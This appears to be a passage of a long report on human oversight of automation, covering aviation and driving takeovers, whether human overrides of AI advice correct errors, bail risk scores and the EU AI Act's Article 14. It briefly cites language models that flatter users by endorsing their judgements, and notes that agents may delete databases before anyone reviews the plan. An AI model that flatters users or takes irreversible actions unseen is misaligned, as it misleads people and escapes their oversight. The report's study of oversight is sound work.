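Perrow's main case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened correctly but failed to close, and cooling water escaped. The indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so operators believed it had closed. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow because a misleading reading led them to think the system had too much water. Part of the reactor core melted.

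Safeguards also interacted at Milford Haven, where the compressor's shutdown protected it but overloaded the flare system. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe a similar problem on ships, where protective trips that work correctly set off so many alarms that the crew may not be able to see which trip has failed. One seafarer told them, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe."

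This objection applies more strongly to some layers than to others. Operators don't have to watch a bund, but every new alarm competes with the existing ones for their attention. At some point, adding another alarm makes the whole set less effective, even if that alarm would be useful by itself.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organizations that run complex and dangerous systems with few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, they found that crews trained constantly, though many members were young and soon moved on. Several people followed the same landing from different positions and listened for one another's mistakes. In busy periods, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Karl Weick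 and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such *high-reliability organizations*, which include paying close attention to small failures and being reluctant to accept simple explanations.

These studies show that people can make redundant checks work, but the researchers chose organizations with good records. A carrier also has thousands of crew members and can practise its main task every day, while refinery operators cannot practise on real explosions. Scott Sagan, who later questioned the value of extra guards, tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had a good public record, but he found a series of near-accidents, some involving safeguards, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

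Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that the Berkeley examples are less tightly coupled than they look, and so don't refute Perrow. A carrier can send an approaching aircraft around for another attempt, and air traffic controllers keep enough space between aircraft to absorb many errors. The crews' habits may work partly because the system leaves time for them.

Perrow's case for inevitable accidents also has weaknesses. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that poor management explains Three Mile Island better than complexity does. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators had also cut back the emergency water. They recognized the problem in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core was not damaged. Engineers at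 the manufacturer wrote memos urging it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

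## Can a person take over in time?

A person can take over in time only if they need less time than remains before harm occurs. The operators at Davis-Besse needed 20 minutes to recognize a stuck valve, and they had that long. In Tempe, the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before impact.

The time needed has five parts. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out, and then the machine needs time to react. A takeover succeeds only if

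noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + the system's response ≤ time before harm.

The parts can overlap, since a driver can grip the wheel while still working out what is happening. The system also takes time to respond, which is easy to forget. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles per hour) when it asks its driver to take over because a lorry has stopped 150 metres ahead. The car would reach the lorry in five seconds. Even under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 64 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake within 2.9 seconds. A driver who brakes just as hard one second after that hits the lorry at about 46 miles per hour.

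In Ashby's game, R can take as long as it likes to answer D's move. We can add a deadline by giving R an extra column for doing nothing. If R answers too late, the outcome comes from that column, even if the answer was correct. So only responses that R can complete in time count towards its variety. An operator who knows 40 procedures that each take a minute has no useful variety against a fault that does harm in 30 seconds. Delay can also move the game to a different row, where the original answer no longer works.

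### How quickly do drivers take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first steered, braked or pressed a button. The experiments gave 520 average times, each for a group of drivers in a particular condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

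Much of this range reflects how long the drivers had to take over. In one experiment, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers were given a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds to take over. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seats first, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster.

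Some of the experiments changed one condition and kept the others the same. These are the average effects:

| Condition | Added to the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Request only visible, instead of audible* | 1.41 seconds |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds |
| First takeover instead of second | 1.00 second |
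| No request at all | 0.58 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect. Holding a device matters partly because the person has to move their arms back to the controls, which in one study took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

Drivers on real roads may well be slower than these averages, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and people respond faster the second time. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry.

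The mean takeover time is also a poor guide to how many drivers will crash. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. With a spread (σ) of 0.4, the mean is 2.7 seconds and about one driver in 200 takes more than seven seconds. With a spread of 0.5, the mean rises only to 2.8 seconds, but about one driver in 50 takes more than seven. Over a million takeovers, the number of responses slower than seven seconds rises from about 5,000 to 20,000.

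Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and spread of takeover times usually rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver probably slow the slowest drivers even more. But published means leave out participants who never responded, even though drivers who can't respond, such as those who have fallen asleep, are the most important cases. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds and that ten is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure, because accidents may come from extreme takeover times that their data cannot show.

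Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. In several experiments, drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver's first movement of the wheel shows that they have begun to act, but they may not yet understand the situation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the French air accident investigation bureau, BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

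One co-pilot took the controls almost at once, a fast takeover by the measure used in driving experiments. But he pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. He needed to do much less. Turbulence made the aircraft roll, but it would have stayed nearly level without any nose-up or nose-down input. A procedure for unreliable airspeed also gave suitable values for pitch and thrust.

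Both co-pilots noticed within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message clearly reported this. Instead, the screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and displayed a maximum speed but no minimum. Another alarm was sounding for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

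The aircraft then approached a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning stopped while the stall was getting worse, because the computers rejected the angle readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the co-pilot later took the correct action and lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

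The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not seen how the trouble began, and the co-pilots could only tell him that they had lost control and tried everything. Less than three minutes remained before the crash, and none of the three pilots identified the stall.

BEA found reasons to doubt that a different crew would have done much better. Crews who had earlier lost their airspeed readings in cruise had never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Air France had trained both co-pilots to handle unreliable airspeed readings, but only at low altitude, and neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude.

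The aircraft's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would steady the flight path, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. But every planned response depended on the crew understanding the situation, so when they lost that understanding, all the responses became unavailable, which BEA calls a "common failure mode".

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings were already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, which pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single angle sensor at a time.

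On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. On 10 March 2019, the difference on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was 59 degrees. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in all.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated by mistake. They would readily recognize the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, and immediately use the trim switches to move the stabilizer back and relieve the force on the column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorized procedure that includes cutting power to the stabilizer's motor. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to classify the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

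Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other alerts. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew received warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These pilots had to explain several symptoms instead of the single one tested in the simulator, and some of the symptoms pointed to other procedures. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

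A 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee revealed that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The certification analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

The pilots also faced a new deadline each time MCAS activated. If they used the trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On Lion Air 610 this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though only partly for the last few, and never found the action that would have stopped MCAS from repeating them.

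On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. After the automation had pushed the nose down several times, the captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor. He restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again, and the crew flew on to their destination.

The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, which was the right response to the original fault. But by then the stabilizer was in a nose-down position, so cutting the power was no longer enough by itself, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before impact, perhaps to move the stabilizer back. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

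### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Debris damaged about 650 wires and punctured a fuel tank. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes how the crew brought the aircraft back.

The captain immediately selected a mode that held the aircraft's altitude and heading, and the autopilot continued to work. Messages about failed systems filled the screen. Since the aircraft remained controllable and had plenty of fuel, the crew decided to circle near the airport while they dealt with the messages. They told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes, but the work took about 50. Throughout, they kept checking whether they had enough fuel to wait.

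Five pilots were in the cockpit because two check captains had joined the usual captain, first officer and second officer. The captain and first officer flew the aircraft and followed the procedures, while the others helped with tasks such as talking to the cabin crew. The second officer walked into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel leaking.

The crew had time to question the computers' recommendations. They decided against further fuel transfers because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. When the landing-distance program gave no result, they entered the data again with the aircraft's actual weight, and the program predicted that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding pattern, and landed an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed.

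On the ground, the crew had the opposite problem to the pilots of Air France 447. Everyone knew that an engine running next to a fuel leak had to be stopped, but debris had cut the wiring needed to shut it down. Firefighters stopped it by drowning it in foam about three hours after landing, and the only term in the sum that mattered during that time was the last one, the system's response.

### Why did one crew have time?

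The flights differed in several ways at once:

| | Air France 447 | 737 MAX accidents | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autopilot** | Disconnected at the start | Off | Kept working |
| **Deadline** | Continuous stall warning after 46 seconds | New push 5 seconds after each correction | Set by the fuel supply |
| **Alerts** | No message identified the fault | Several symptoms of one bad sensor | Many failures, with procedures |
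| **Pilots in the cockpit** | Two, later three | Two | Five |

The flight that landed safely in Singapore had extra pilots. The ATSB thought that the normal crew would probably have responded in a similar way without them, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. Extra people help most when there is time to brief them. On Air France 447, a third pilot joined the crew too late to learn what had happened.

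These flights cannot show how often pilots succeed, because they are famous for how they ended. They are also harder to compare because Qantas 32 never lost the basic information a pilot needs to fly. The two Lion Air flights make the fairest comparison, since the aircraft and the fault were the same. They show that a crew could survive the fault, but not what proportion of crews would, which a designer needs to know.

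A few cases can still refute a general assumption. Boeing's analysis relied on crews acting promptly and correctly, but the NTSB found that the crews on the three flights with a faulty sensor responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Qantas 32 likewise shows that a long list of alerts need not overwhelm a crew, who can work through it if the aircraft stays steady while they read.

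### Warning people earlier

Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors over new kinds of alert. In the lorry example, the driver had to brake within 2.9 seconds. With the narrower spread of takeover times, 37 percent of drivers would be too late. If the car detected the lorry at 300 metres, the driver would have 7.9 seconds, and only about one in 500 would be too late. This second estimate is somewhat optimistic, because drivers take longer when they have more time, but the improvement would still be large.

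Distant objects are harder to identify, so a car that detects objects further ahead and warns about all of them will give more false alarms. Some failures cannot be predicted. The crew of Air France 447 expected turbulence but had no warning that they were about to lose their airspeed readings.

### Showing what the system knows

A better display can shorten the time a person needs to understand a problem. BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a specific problem, as they did on Air France 447. The NTSB asked the FAA to require diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. FAA researchers had already pointed out in 1996 that pilots could struggle to find the main failure among its side effects.

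US rules for airliners already require alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify a problem and decide what to do. The crew must be able to understand the alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear together. But the 737 MAX entered service under rules of this kind, which suggests that the requirement achieves little unless someone tests realistic combinations of alerts on pilots who have not been told what to expect.

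*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates head-up displays with about 15 percent shorter takeover times for drivers. A display that diagnoses faults must also be accurate. If such a display had relied on the same sensor as MCAS, it might have directed the crew to the wrong procedure.

Training can shorten the same stage. Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from a full stall and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed. The Air France co-pilots had practised neither at high altitude. However, BEA noted that pilots in a simulator usually know roughly which failure to expect, so the exercise leaves out much of the surprise.

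### Handing over gradually

An autopilot that disconnects leaves the pilot with the whole task when they understand the situation least. It could instead hold the last steady pitch and thrust for a while and warn the crew that the airspeed readings may be unreliable. On Air France 447, this might have given the co-pilots time to find the procedure, though the old settings may soon become wrong in rough air or close to the ground.

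When control is shared, everyone also has to know who has it. The two co-pilots of Air France 447 took control from each other without saying so, and at one point both were moving their sidesticks, though neither could easily see what the other was doing with his. A car that keeps steering while its driver begins to steer could cause similar confusion, so it needs to signal clearly when the driver has full control.

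### Automation that can wait

The most reliable remedy is for the machine to stay safe until someone is ready to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, requires this. After asking the driver to take over, the car has to keep driving. If the driver does not respond, it slows down and stops by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It also has to check that the driver is available, so it should detect if the driver falls asleep.

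With the lognormal times used above, between one driver in 4,000 and one in 360 would take more than ten seconds to take over. Under the regulation, their cars would stop rather than continue uncontrolled, but a motorway lane is not a safe place to stop.

An aircraft cannot stop while its pilots diagnose a fault, but its designers can keep the fault from making things steadily worse in the meantime. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle sensors and stay off if they disagree. MCAS now pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter the push with the control column alone. A crew with a faulty sensor may still face a shaking column and conflicting readings, but they no longer have to diagnose the fault while MCAS repeatedly pushes the nose down.

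## Does the power to overrule a system correct its errors?

A judge reading a risk score, or an official reading a recommendation about a benefit claim, usually has the authority to overrule the system and enough time to do so, whereas a pilot may have only seconds. That authority corrects errors only if the overseer can tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones well enough for good overrides to outnumber bad ones.

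Suppose a system recommends whether to approve each of 1,000 claims for housing benefit, and an official reviews every recommendation. These are four possible results:

| Official overturns | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10% of all recommendations, at random** | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| **60% of wrong ones, 10% of right ones** | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
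| **60% of wrong ones, 5% of right ones** | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| **The same, with a better system** | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

The official in the second row is six times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, which is far better than chance. The number of errors still rises, because there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. If e is the system's error rate, h the share of wrong answers that the overseer overturns and f the share of right ones, overrides reduce errors only if

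h/f > (1 − e)/e.

When there are only two possible answers, overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are correct. If h is the share of the system's wrong answers that the official overrides and f is the share of its right answers that the official overrides, h/f must exceed 9 when the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 49 when it is wrong 2 percent of the time. An official who improved the results of an old system can therefore worsen those of a more accurate replacement while being just as careful as before.

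The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may not find the right one. It can also be too strict, because it counts all errors equally. If a wrongly refused family loses its home and a wrongly approved claim only costs some money, an official who mostly overturns refusals may make more errors but do less harm.

### Do people and AI do better together?

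Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare different tasks; on this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone.

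The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying images of birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

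The AI was right equally often in both tasks, so the number of errors to correct was the same, but the people differed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

The combination also did worse than the better partner, by 0.27, in tasks that required a choice between fixed options. It did better by 0.19 in tasks where people had to create something, such as writing, although this difference could be due to chance.

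Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers in the October 2026 version hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the pattern matches their earlier analysis.

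The "better partner" is a demanding benchmark because a manager does not always know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. It is still the right benchmark for whether overrides correct errors, because a person who improves greatly with the AI's help may be following good advice while adding mistakes of their own.

Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work. Researchers did not assign these arrangements at random across the studies, so something else may explain the difference. But it makes sense to give people the parts they do well, instead of asking them to approve or reject everything.

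### Doctors with a good adviser

Three recent randomized trials in medicine, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), follow the same pattern. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the same group's second trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors improved whether they consulted an AI system before or after forming their own opinion, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone.

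*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to test the condition for useful overrides. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

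The published counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so it did better alone than the doctors did with its help. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. They were therefore about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. To do better than the assistant alone, they needed to be more than seven times as likely.

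The assistant ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that has since fallen well behind the best. With a more accurate model, the doctors would have had to be even more selective about when to overrule it. On the other hand, a written question contains everything the doctor is allowed to know, whereas in a clinic the doctor can examine the patient and may notice something nobody entered into the system.

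Doctors were more likely to accept the assistant's answer when its sources seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the assistant was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 77 percent of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34 percent if none did. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These last two groups are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, when a source seems to support a wrong answer, the doctor loses one of the few signs of the error.

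This may be partly why research on explanations has produced mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect in their first analysis, but found a larger improvement over people alone in the second. An explanation makes advice more persuasive, which helps when the advice is good. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

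### Judges who overrule risk scores

American judges often decide on bail with the help of a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. These decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in a large city. Some judges release more people than others, and their cases show how defendants with similar scores behave when released. They then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with each judge's overall release rate unchanged. This separates a judge's leniency from their skill at prediction.

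The judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The skilled judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. Their advantage seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A single rule for all judges would therefore either allow many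 harmful overrides or prevent the useful ones.

In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, the judge made fewer errors than automatically following the tool would have produced, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 1,900 bail hearings in which the judge either did or did not receive the tool's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25 percent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

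The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the risk level at which it recommends bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still set that level too low. In that case, a judge who ignores many of its harsh recommendations improves the results.

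Judges may not respond much to such tools. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Laws that rely on a person

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) sorted 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that the person can disagree with the system, understands it and considers other information.

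Green argues that none of these approaches reliably prevents errors. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one without thinking. Officials with real discretion often overrule algorithms for the worse. "Meaningful" oversight is also unreliable, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers and automation bias persists even after training. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe.

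The conclusion is too broad if it means that overrides never help, since the judge in Dane County and the skilled judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues are exceptions. Much of the evidence also comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field for relying on theory or on controlled studies of this kind and doing little research on how people oversee systems at work. Green's position is still sound as a rule about the burden of proof. An agency that relies on overrides to make a system safe should show that its own staff make good ones.

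### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and decisions about public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of this requirement.

The first requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system or identifies measures for the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, to carry out.

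The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

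Most of this list matches the conditions of Sterz and colleagues for an effective overseer, since it covers both knowledge and the power to act. The item on automation bias is weaker because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, and someone who understands automation bias may still miss an error. The article also sets no standard for how often an overseer must be right, so an official could have every ability on the list and still spoil more decisions than they correct.

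The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The hospital studies of double-checking suggest that this separation is important. However, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

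None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. *Article 14* now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation also softened a general duty on companies to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support that literacy.

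### How could a company prove that oversight works?

There is no final European standard for this. The most relevant draft is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a proposed European standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition in August. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, the independence of reviewers and testing for automation bias. Spain's national AI agency, AESIA (2025), offers practical recommendations until the standards are ready.

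The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines on meeting the requirements are still to come, and neither set will be binding.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the expected testing methods range from simple checklists to experiments in the setting where people will use the system. A checklist can show that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone presses it at the right time. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseers can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Only the last is easy to check without observing people.

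A direct test would give overseers past cases with known answers, including some that the system got wrong, and measure h and f. A company could then compare h/f with the ratio that its system's error rate requires. The better the system, the larger this test has to be. Suppose a system is wrong 2 percent of the time and its overseers catch 60 percent of the errors. Their overrides will do more good than harm only if they overturn less than about 1.2 percent of its right answers. In a test with 300 right answers, that allows three wrong overrides, so one or two unlucky cases could decide the result.

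The test would also have to resemble normal work, since people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. A company could mix a few test cases into the daily workload, as airports do with X-ray images.

### Who takes the blame?

Green's second objection is that oversight rules move responsibility from the people who choose a system to the people who have to work with it. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff and, when something goes wrong, blame the staff for not overruling it. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for its precision but answered critics by calling it a "second opinion".

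Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system. Green holds the system's vendors and the chief more responsible than the officers.

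Algorithms can also shift blame away from individuals. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where an algorithm's recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges who release someone on an algorithm's advice expect less criticism if the person commits a crime.

Defenders of human oversight answer that accuracy is not its only purpose. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add accountability and empathy. Accountability requires a person or company, because an AI system cannot be liable for its mistakes or compensate anyone. To illustrate empathy, they describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student is caring for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline, which a fixed rule would not allow.

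The defence is strongest where the affected person can contest the decision. The official who overturned 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones raised the number of errors from 100 to 130. Suppose the same official reviews only refusals that applicants appeal against, and 40 of every 100 are wrong. The official corrects 24 of them but wrongly overturns 6 correct refusals, which reduces the errors from 40 to 22. The official's judgement is no better than before, but a much larger share of the cases are wrong. An applicant may also supply a missing payslip or point out that the system has confused them with somebody else.

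Appeals still leave many errors uncorrected. People have little reason to appeal against a mistake in their own favour. Green adds that people can appeal only after they have suffered the harm, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. A right of appeal therefore does not excuse an agency for using a system that makes many mistakes.

Article 14 places its main duties on providers, who must make oversight possible, and another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 therefore does not itself make the overseer a scapegoat. But the Act does not directly settle who is liable when oversight fails, and an employer could still punish an official who had 30 seconds for each case. Corrêa and colleagues also criticize the Act for how it divides duties between providers and deployers, and for saying too little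 about how organizations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

A person who can hear an objection, explain a decision and change it is valuable even if average accuracy stays the same. But an agency should count that person as a safeguard against the system's errors only if it has evidence that their overrides help. Green would require agencies to publish this evidence and their reasons for using an algorithm at all, and to get public approval before they start. This would make the people who choose the system accountable for it, but it would take time, and a public review can approve a bad system.

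### The people around the system

An overseer's skill may depend as much on colleagues as on what the system displays. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that research and the AI Act both focus too much on one person and one machine. On this view, good oversight comes from the relationships that the professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

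Banks worries that AI will weaken the first of these. A doctor who gets a confident answer from a machine has less reason to ask a colleague, and so loses a chance to learn from that colleague. Chatbots may make this worse by agreeing too readily. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

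This theory comes from sociology, and Banks does not test whether stronger relationships lead to better overrides. Angelova and colleagues found differences between judges, and if the best judges know which facts about a defendant matter, the theory suggests that the others might learn this by discussing cases with them, though no one has shown that they would.

The relationship with developers matters because an override changes only one decision. Suppose an official notices that the benefit system miscalculates the income of self-employed applicants. Overruling it corrects the claim the official is reviewing. If the official can also reach a developer who will fix the calculation, later self-employed applicants won't depend on an official noticing the same error.

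## Can people keep control of AI agents?

An AI agent may do something hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a message, before anyone has seen what it plans to do, whereas an official who wrongly refuses a housing benefit claim can usually reverse the decision later. Agents also differ from refineries and autopilots in ways that weaken several of the usual means of control.

### What is new about agents?

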